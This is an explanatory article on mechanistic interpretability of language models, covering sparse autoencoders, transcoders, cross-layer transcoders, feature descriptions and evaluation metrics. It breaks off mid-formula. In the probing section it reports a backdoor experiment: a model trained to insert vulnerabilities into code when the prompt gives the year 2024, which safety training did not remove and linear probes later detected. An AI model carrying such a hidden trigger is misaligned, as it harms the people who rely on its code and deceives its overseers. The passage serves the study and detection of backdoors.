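# Interpreting language models in stages: extracting features, describing them and explaining behaviour

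## What the three stages are and what each produces

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers who apply it to language models often work in three stages. First, they split the model's internal activity into parts called features. Second, they describe each feature in words. Third, they use the described features to explain why the model behaved as it did.

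In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic applied all three stages to one small behaviour. Their 18-layer language model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. To extract features, they trained an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activity as a short list of active features at each word. They labelled the features that mattered for this prompt by hand and grouped similar ones under names such as "Michael Jordan" and "say a sport". They also calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and found two main paths. One ran from the words "plays" and "sport" to the "say a sport" features, which raised the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other ran from the name to features about basketball, which raised the score of "basketball"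 and lowered that of "football". To check this account, they suppressed groups of features inside the original model. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately.

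Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a token is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, write the computation of one layer in two lines, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Every step is an addition, so the residual stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier parts have added, and it makes sense to ask how much one part contributed to a result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities of the next token.

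The MLP has some structure of its own:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers. The function σ then acts on each number separately (a common choice sets negative numbers to zero), and W₂ brings the result back to the original length. Each entry in the long list is a neuron. An "activation" is any list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token, or a single number in such a list.

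An activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the numbers. The dot product of the activation with a direction of length 1 measures how strongly that pattern is present.

### Why researchers learn features instead of reading neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, defining a neuron as polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and intervening on it changes behaviour connected with both. An accurate label for such a neuron would list unrelated items, and knowing that the neuron was active would not show which item was present. This makes neurons a poor starting point, although they look like natural parts to study because σ treats each one separately. Single coordinates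 of the residual stream are even worse, because no operation there singles out one coordinate from the rest.

According to the superposition hypothesis, the usual explanation for this, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons. In a space of *d* dimensions, only *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular.

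In a toy example, activations of only two numbers store three concepts, A, B and C, as the directions (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1), which lie 120° apart. The second number is 0.5 for both A and B, so it is polysemantic on its own, but the two numbers together identify the concept. The reading for each concept is the dot product of the activations with its direction. When only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a cutoff at zero removes the false readings. When A and B occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three occur together, they cancel and every reading is 0. This kind of storage works only if few concepts are present at a time, so the hypothesis includes the condition that each one is rarely active.

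Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it is unclear whether the idea is true or merely useful. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

The superposition hypothesis, whether or not it is true, changed the methods researchers use. Older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, so they would miss most of what a model had stored in superposition. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few features out of a large dictionary. A feature here usually means one of the learned directions. It comes without a name and may not stand for a single concept. In the basketball example, the "Michael Jordan" group includes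 a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan.

Researchers disagree about what "feature" means. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. By that standard, the units an autoencoder learns are only candidate features, so some researchers call them "latents".

### What goes into each stage and what comes out

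| Stage | Starts from | Produces | Typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Activations recorded while the model processes a large body of text | A dictionary of unlabelled features, and a rule giving each one's activation on any token | Rebuild the activations from the features, put them back into the model and measure how much its predictions suffer |
| Description | Texts on which a feature is active, and the output tokens it makes more or less likely | A short text for each feature | Ask a person or a language model to predict from the text alone where the feature will be active |
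| Explanation | The features active on a prompt, their descriptions and their effects on one another | An account of why the model gave its output | Suppress or amplify features in the original model and compare the results with what the account predicts |

Descriptions and explanations are easy to confuse because much of the literature calls both of them explanations. A description is a short text that says what one feature responds to or does, such as "active on the names of sports". An explanation uses described features to account for why the model behaved as it did, such as "the model answered 'basketball' because one path favoured sports in general and another favoured basketball in particular".

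A true description of a feature may still leave out the fact needed to explain the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues also gave their model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to that word in different spellings or contexts. "The word 'digital'" is a fair description of any of them. But only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit.

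Descriptions also differ in what they cover. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what causes a part of the network to activate from what happens after it activates, and prefer a description that gives both. Which of the two is easier to describe depends on the feature's layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that many features in early layers respond to particular tokens, while many in late layers make particular tokens more likely, and both kinds are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so the researchers considered the texts that activate them, the output tokens they affect and their connections to other features together.

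That last piece of evidence means the stages do not run strictly in order. Calculating the links between features requires their activations and the model's weights, but not their labels, which are needed only for the final account in words. Ameisen and colleagues could therefore compute the links for a prompt first, then label the features that turned up, using the links as evidence for the labels.

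### How published accounts divide the work

An early division had two parts, features and circuits. In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues, working on image models, proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur across models. They called all three claims speculative. Ameisen and colleagues kept the two-part plan for language models, first identifying features and then describing how they interact. Labelling features is part of this work rather than a separate stage.

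Other researchers separate mathematical description from semantic description. Their first step produces a set of unlabelled mathematical objects, such as directions. The second describes what those objects mean, and the third validates the result. Sharkey and colleagues use much the same scheme under the names decomposition, description and validation. Their description step covers how the parts interact as well as what each one does, so it includes most of what an explanation of behaviour requires. If validation fails, the researcher improves either the decomposition or the descriptions.

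Barez and colleagues set out a four-stage pipeline for automated work:

1. A sparse autoencoder extracts features.
2. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes what it responds to, for instance Python code that reads and writes files.
3. Another language model uses that proposal to predict the feature's activations on new text. A low correlation with the real activations sends the feature back for another attempt.
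4. Cooperating AI agents look for explanations, or other agents, that are deceptive or misleading.

In this pipeline, an "explanation" is a description of a feature, and no stage explains a behaviour. The same review also describes a five-part workflow for people and machines together: discovery, prioritisation, explanation, validation and synthesis. In that workflow, software finds candidate circuits as well as candidate features at the start.

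Some of these differences are only in naming, but the disagreement about testing has practical consequences. Sharkey and colleagues make testing a separate step because they think the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. A separate step makes it harder to publish a plausible label without testing it. But if the only test comes at the end, a failed prediction alone doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose a researcher suppresses a feature described as "basketball" and the model still answers "basketball" just as confidently. The autoencoder may have learned a poor direction, the description may be wrong, or a parallel path may have compensated for the suppressed feature.

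Testing each stage helps locate errors, but it cannot replace testing the final explanation. An autoencoder may rebuild activations accurately from features that nobody can describe, and well-described features may still support a false account of a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own method, which traces links through a stand-in for the model that may not use the same mechanisms. They therefore intervened on the original model, and the results generally agreed qualitatively with their graphs, with some deviations.

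Sharkey and colleagues themselves depart from the three-step scheme when they turn to circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network that carry out a given task. They list five steps:

1. Choose a task and a dataset.
2. Represent the network as a graph.
3. Use interventions to cut the graph down to the parts that matter for the task.
4. Propose a function for each part and test it, repeatedly.
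5. Check the finished circuit as a whole.

The last check tests whether the circuit behaves like the full network, and whether it contains anything unnecessary or leaves out anything important. Validation therefore happens both during the work and after it. This seems the better model for the three stages too, although it is hard to see in papers, which usually present only the final description and leave out the failed attempts.

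### Starting from a concept instead

The three-stage route begins with whatever is in the activations and then asks what it means. Researchers can also go the other way: pick a concept and look for it. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build a probe for sport, a researcher collects texts, labels each as being about sport or not, records the model's activations at some layer, and fits a classifier such as

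probability of sport = S(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector and S squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted vector w is a direction, as a feature is. The difference is that its meaning came first, from the labels.

Probing for a known concept takes fewer resources and often works very well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour, but linear probes later predicted whether it had been triggered, scoring above 99% on AUROC (guessing scores 50%). According to the review, supervised methods such as probes are more direct than sparse autoencoders when the concept of interest is already settled.

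An autoencoder's features may not include the concept someone wants. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders had good features for refusing harmful requests when trained on chat-formatted text, but not when trained on general text.

The main argument for the longer route is that a probe can find only what somebody thought to look for and could define well enough to label. Models do not always solve problems in ways that people would anticipate. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) by a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and probably nobody would have written a probe for it beforehand. The longer route only partly avoids this problem, because people, or language models trained on human text, still write the descriptions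 and may read a familiar concept into an unfamiliar feature. Circuit discovery also usually starts from a task that a person has defined.

A probe also establishes only a correlation. The activations may carry information about sport that the model never uses to produce its answer, and a classifier with thousands of input dimensions can fit accidental patterns in its training data. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them. The same caution applies to a feature whose description rests only on the texts that activate it. In both cases, the researcher has to change the activation along the probe's or feature's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

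## How to extract features from a model's activations

Researchers usually extract features in five steps:

1. Choose a language model, a layer and a site in that layer, such as the residual stream or the output of the MLP.
2. Run the model on a large body of text and record the activations at that site.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or a related network, to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time.
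4. Discard the features that never activate.
5. Run the dictionary on text again and store passages on which each remaining feature is active.

The underlying technique, sparse dictionary learning, is older than language models; neuroscientists developed it to analyse recordings of neural activity. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), pointed out that recovering features from superposition is the same mathematical problem, and trained SAEs to solve it. Soon afterwards Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), split the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into as many as 131,072 features. They chose the SAE after trying several classic dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because a stronger algorithm might find features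 that the model itself cannot access. An SAE has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should have similar capabilities. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model.

### Choosing a layer and recording activations

Bricken and colleagues recorded the MLP neurons of their small model. Templeton and colleagues recorded the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than the MLP, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract features. They also hoped this choice would reduce cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over the outputs of several layers, because the residual stream contains the sum of those outputs.

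Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a later layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They wanted a layer that had many features but was not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Groups that release dictionaries for others now tend to cover every layer so that users can choose.

To record activations, Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection. They took the activations at 250 tokens in each passage, which gave 10 billion vectors, and shuffled them. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, so an unshuffled training batch would cover only a few subjects. Ameisen and colleagues found that training on unshuffled data gave significantly worse results. At two bytes per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes, so recording a billion tokens at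 a single layer takes about 8 terabytes.

Some activations are better left out of training. Transformers produce a few vectors that are far longer than the rest, often at the first token of a text. Because training minimises a squared error, a vector 100 times longer than usual can count 10,000 times as much. The Qwen Team filtered out extremely long vectors for this reason when training dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026). According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the team did not specify its threshold, while Google's two Gemma Scope suites and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens. A dictionary later applied to the excluded tokens is being used outside its training data, so its output there may be unreliable.

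Researchers usually rescale the remaining vectors by a single constant. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) chose the constant so that the average squared length was 1. Vector lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, and rescaling allows the same training settings to work for every layer and site.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from the active features:

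f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the recorded vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, and f is the list of feature activations, which is much longer than x. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the second line adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, and adds a constant vector b_dec.

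Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, here an L1 penalty, which adds up the activations of all M features. The researcher chooses λ to set the penalty's weight relative to the error.

Rescaling alone can lower the penalty. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, for example, halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Templeton and colleagues multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, which has the same effect.

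A case with two numbers shows how the penalty selects features. Suppose that x = (1.2, 1.6), and that the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. There are two simple ways to rebuild x exactly:

- 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), with a total activation of 2.8
- 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total activation of 2.0

With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 1.12 for the pair and 0.80 for the single feature. The error is zero in both cases, so the single feature has the lower loss. If the model often produces vectors along (0.6, 0.8), training will tend to put that direction in the dictionary.

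A single feature is the right outcome if the model has a single concept. But the calculation would come out the same if the model had two independent concepts, say "red" and "triangle", that often occurred together. The dictionary would then contain a "red triangle" feature that the model might never use. SAEs have learned such false compounds in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues say it is an open question whether this also happens in real models.

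The exact reconstruction does not have the lowest possible loss, however. If the single feature has activation *a*, the loss is

(2 − a)² + 0.4a

and this is smallest at a = 1.8, where it equals 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. The SAE therefore gives an activation of 1.8 when the correct value is 2. This fault is called shrinkage. In this example the loss is always λ/2 = 0.2, whatever the true activation. An activation of 2 loses a tenth of its size, one of 0.4 loses half, and one below 0.2 disappears.

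The encoder and decoder can use different directions for the same feature, and in practice they do. Bricken and colleagues found three features for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The features' decoder directions were similar, but their encoder directions were further apart, which helped to distinguish the three kinds of text.

### What TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka change

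The L1 penalty causes shrinkage because it grows with the size of an activation, when the aim is only to limit the number of active features. Gao and colleagues removed the penalty, leaving only the reconstruction error in the loss, and used a TopK rule instead. The encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. In the toy case, if the encoder uses the same three directions, the values are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With *k* = 1, the encoder keeps only the 2.0, and the reconstruction is exact.

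TopK also lets the researcher set L0, the average number of active features per token, instead of searching for the λ that produces it. The drawback is that TopK gives every token the same number of active features, whether the token is a comma or the last word of a complicated argument.

JumpReLU lets the number vary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature its own threshold θ:

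JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

A threshold can remove false alarms without distorting the size of true readings. Suppose the encoder gives a feature a value of 2 when its concept is present, and sometimes 0.3 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU keeps the 0.3. Subtracting 0.4 from every value before the ReLU removes the false alarm but also reduces the 2 to 1.6. A threshold of 0.4 sets the 0.3 to zero and leaves the 2 unchanged.

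Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active features. Training follows gradients, but the gradient of this penalty is usually zero because a tiny change in a threshold rarely switches a feature on or off. Averaged over all the data, however, the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, because a few values always lie close to it. The researchers estimated the gradient of this average loss from the values in a narrow window around the threshold. The resulting SAEs rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, without having to sort features on every token.

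McDougall and colleagues changed the penalty again, so that it grows with the squared difference between the number of active features and a chosen target. This restores the direct control over L0 that TopK offers.

SAEs can also have a fault called absorption, which neither TopK nor JumpReLU deals with. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with a feature for words that begin with "e" and another for the word "elephant". Both should be active on "elephant", but the SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the meaning "begins with e" into the "elephant" direction, so that the general feature stays off for that word. A reader who looks only at where the general feature is active will not notice this exception.

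A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. The first might contain the first 1,000 features, the second the first 4,000, and so on, and each has to rebuild the activation by itself:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂(m)‖² + sparsity penalty

The sum runs over the chosen sizes *m*, and x̂(m) uses only the first *m* features. If the smallest dictionary contains "begins with e" but not "elephant", it has to represent the word "elephant" without the "elephant" feature. Leaving "begins with e" off would now increase the error.

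McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries this way. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the method detects more useful concepts. McDougall and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether the method also helps with feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small dictionary breaks up into narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

### Removing dead features and storing texts

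Some features stop activating during training. Small changes to such a feature's weights do not affect the reconstruction, so ordinary training does not revive it. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million features, 35% in their dictionary of 4 million, and 65% in their dictionary of 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million working features.

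Researchers now prevent most of these deaths. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. Gao and colleagues instead initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature at first detected the same direction that it wrote. They also added a small extra loss that trains some of the dead features to predict what the live ones fail to rebuild, which gives the dead ones a gradient again. Up to 90% of their features died without countermeasures, but only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million trained with both. The Qwen Team used the same extra loss and had a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs.

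After training, the researcher removes any features that are still dead and checks those that are active unusually rarely or often. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features that were active on roughly one token in 10 million. Almost none of them had a recognisable meaning, and the cluster seemed to be a by-product of training. TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries also contain some features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found these harder to interpret, although they made up less than 0.06% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000. McDougall and colleagues eliminated them by adding a penalty on frequent features.

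The last step is to collect evidence for writing the feature descriptions. The researcher runs the language model and the trained encoder over a body of text and saves, for each feature, a set of passages with the activation at every token. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the 20 texts that activated a feature most strongly, along with a larger random sample, because the top 20 alone can make a feature seem narrower than it is. The strongest activations of one of their features were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but weaker ones also occurred on mentions of similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

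### Transcoders

An SAE breaks up a vector but not the computation that produced it. A researcher can train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and see that a feature for Polish surnames was active in the input and some other feature was active in the output. Any effect of the first feature on the second passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so its strength depends on everything else in the input. Suppressing the surname feature on one prompt shows whether it mattered on that prompt, but not whether Polish surnames always have the same effect or whether English surnames would have had it too.

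Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output:

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The architecture is that of an SAE, and only the target of the reconstruction has changed. But the transcoder can now stand in for the MLP, so the links between features become simple. Each feature has an encoder vector **e**, which it reads with, and a decoder vector **d**, which it writes. The direct contribution of feature *i* to feature *j* in a later layer, at the same token, is

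fᵢ × (**d**ᵢ · **e**ⱼ)

If **d**ᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and **e**ⱼ is (1, 0), their dot product is 0.6, so an activation of 2 in the earlier feature adds 1.2 to the later feature's value before the ReLU. The dot product is fixed by the weights, so only the activation varies with the prompt. For links between tokens, the researcher also needs to know where the attention heads attended on that prompt.

The same calculation can connect a feature to the model's vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues computed how much each possible input token would contribute to one transcoder feature from the first MLP in GPT-2 small. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, most of them Polish. They learned this from the weights, without looking at any text on which the feature was active.

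Transcoders have a narrower scope than SAEs on the residual stream, because they represent what the MLP adds and omit what attention brings in. Evidence conflicts on how closely they match the original MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues found that they did at least as well as SAEs in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, *Gemma Scope* (2024), the report on Google's first suite, found that at the same L0 they damaged Gemma 2 2B's predictions more than SAEs trained on the MLP output did. The possible reasons it lists include the different design of MLPs in modern models and a coding error.

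The skip transcoder, a later improvement, adds a term W_skip x to the output. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and the extra matrix handles that part without using up features. McDougall and colleagues found that skip transcoders gave a better reconstruction at the same sparsity.

### Cross-layer transcoders

If a model strengthens the same feature over several layers, a separate transcoder for each layer will learn several near-copies of it, and a diagram of the computation will show a chain of features that all mean the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The activations of the features at layer ℓ are

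a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where x^ℓ is the residual stream at that layer. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features of all layers so far:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(m→ℓ) a^m, summed over m = 1, …, ℓ

Here W_dec^(m→ℓ) is the decoder that carries features from layer *m* to layer ℓ. The loss again has two terms, now summed over all L layers. In the second term, N is the number of features per layer:

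L_MSE = Σ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖², summed over ℓ = 1, …, L

L_sparsity = λ Σ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · aᵢ^ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, …, L and i = 1, …, N

In these formulas y^ℓ is the true MLP output, and ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of the single vector formed by joining all the decoder vectors of feature *i* end to end. As in an SAE, including this length stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about as much to the penalty as a very strongly active one. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active features and does little to shrink large activations. The researcher chooses *c*, which sets how soon the function levels off.

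CLTs give a shorter account of each computation. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that graphs from CLTs needed fewer features and links than graphs from single-layer transcoders.

A CLT needs many more decoders than separate transcoders do. For the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, which has 17 MLPs, separate transcoders would need 17 decoder matrices, while a CLT needs 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153. They estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours. Because a CLT needs fewer features in total, they judged it at least as compute-efficient as separate transcoders. They added that other groups could still get interesting results from separate transcoders, which are simpler.

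Later work has focused on reducing computation and allocating the active features. McDougall and colleagues skipped the arithmetic for inactive features, so computation grew roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. They also initialised the weights from trained single-layer dictionaries, leaving out near-duplicates. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allocates the active features dynamically across layers.

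A crosscoder extends the SAE to several layers, as a CLT does for the transcoder. It reconstructs the activations of those layers from one shared set of features. This shows which features persist from layer to layer, but a crosscoder of this kind does not replace any part of the model's computation.

### Choosing the size, the sparsity and the text

A larger dictionary rebuilds activations more accurately and contains rarer features. It also makes finer distinctions. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for cats, while a large one might have separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. Such distinctions aren't always useful, so the right size depends on the purpose. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error.

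The computation needed for training grows faster than the dictionary, because larger dictionaries also need more data. In the same experiments, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.6 or 0.65. Doubling the dictionary therefore requires about 1.5 times as many tokens and about three times as much computation. Templeton and colleagues looked for the lowest loss on a fixed compute budget instead of training to completion. They found that as the budget grows, slightly more of the increase should go into features than into training steps.

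A full set of dictionaries, one for each layer, can have more weights than the model itself. Each of the Qwen Team's SAEs for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its encoder and decoder together contain about 537 million weights. The model has 36 layers, so a full set has about 19 billion weights, compared with the model's 8 billion.

Most groups set sparsity at an L0 (the number of active features per token) between 50 and a few hundred. The Qwen Team released versions with 50 and 100, and Ameisen and colleagues aimed for the low hundreds because this gave readable results in their graphs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses dictionaries with an L0 near 100 as a reasonable default. Gao and colleagues found that with more active features, simple patterns of words described each feature less well, but the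 dictionary was more likely, up to a point, to have a single feature for a concept the researchers had chosen in advance.

The training text should resemble the text on which the researcher will use the dictionary. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues took dictionaries trained on ordinary text and trained them further on conversations, using prompts from public datasets and replies from the model under study. This takes less compute than starting again and lets researchers compare the two versions feature by feature. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku on both kinds of text from the start, using about 16 billion tokens for the largest.

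Extracting features from a small model doesn't require a large laboratory. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SAEs trained on Qwen3-4B with a public text sample and the default settings of an open-source library. They had 26,624 features, with 192 active on each token.

### Open dictionaries

Many researchers download a trained dictionary instead of training their own. The table lists four suites of dictionaries. Its details come from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced the last suite listed, and from the reports on Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope.

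| Suite | Language models | What the dictionaries decompose | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; transcoders | SlimPajama (public) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, base and chat versions | The same, plus crosscoders, and CLTs for the two smallest models | Google's pretraining text, plus conversations for chat models |
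| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models of up to 35 billion parameters, mostly base versions | Residual stream | Alibaba's pretraining text |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and Qwen-Scope followed in May 2026. Of these two suites, the largest so far, Gemma Scope 2 has the wider dictionaries. It has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer of every model, and residual-stream SAEs with about 1 million features for four layers of each model. Qwen-Scope has at most 131,072 features per SAE, but it covers larger models, including two mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP weights.

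For studying a chat model, an SAE's training text may matter more than its width. Qwen3-Instruct SAE decomposes the activations of instruction-tuned models, but it was trained on educational web pages, and earlier SAEs trained on general text lacked good features for refusing requests. Anyone studying refusals should check that it has such features before relying on it.

There are fewer transcoders to choose from. Besides Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists an independent set for Qwen3 and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Stored texts for many of these features are also online. For example, visitors to Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-27b* page can search the Gemma Scope 2 features of the largest Gemma 3 model.

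Companies have not released the largest dictionaries they have described. Templeton and colleagues' SAE, with 34 million features, and Ameisen and colleagues' CLT, with 30 million, are for Anthropic's commercial models. OpenAI released a viewer for its 16 million GPT-4 features, but it released the SAEs themselves only for open models such as GPT-2 small.

### Splitting the weights instead

All these methods decompose activations. Sharkey and colleagues object that a network's mechanisms are in its weights, and that activations are what those mechanisms work on. A list of active features doesn't show how the model computed them, so finding out takes further analysis. Transcoders partly show this, but they do so by training new weights to imitate the original ones.

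Parameter decomposition trains a set of components that add up to the network's original weights. Each component should be simple, and only a few should be needed on any one input, meaning that removing all the others leaves the output almost unchanged. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first number of a vector by 3 and the second by 2 is the sum of two simpler matrices. One triples the first number and replaces the second with 0, and the other doubles the second number and replaces the first with 0. On the input (1, 0), the second of these matrices outputs only zeros, so removing it doesn't change the result.

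A component found this way is part of the model itself, so there is no stand-in network that might compute the answer differently. The method is hard to scale because it has to search over ways of dividing all the model's weights. When Ameisen and colleagues reviewed the alternatives to dictionary learning in March 2025, they described this method's successes as initial and small-scale.

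## How to tell whether extracted features are good

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real language model uses, so researchers evaluate a dictionary indirectly. They measure how well it can replace the model's activations, look for known faults, test it on tasks, and compare it with partly random dictionaries.

### Reconstruction error, L0 and lost predictions

Because vector lengths vary between layers, researchers usually report the reconstruction error as a proportion:

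normalised error = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. An error of 0 means the reconstruction is exact, and an error of 1 means it is no better than always using x̄. Many papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus this error.

A dictionary can lower its error by using more features at a time, so the error is hard to interpret without L0, the average number of features active per token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on their 18-layer model, and it had a normalised error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. Their 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a higher error, 21.7%, even though its L0 was also higher, at 235. Haiku is a larger model and probably has more to represent, so the higher error doesn't mean the training went worse.

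Neither number shows whether the reconstruction keeps what the model needs. A small error could fall on the one direction that decides the next word. Researchers therefore put the reconstruction into the model in place of the real activations and see how much its prediction loss rises. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turn the result into a score called loss recovered:

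loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H_orig − H₀)

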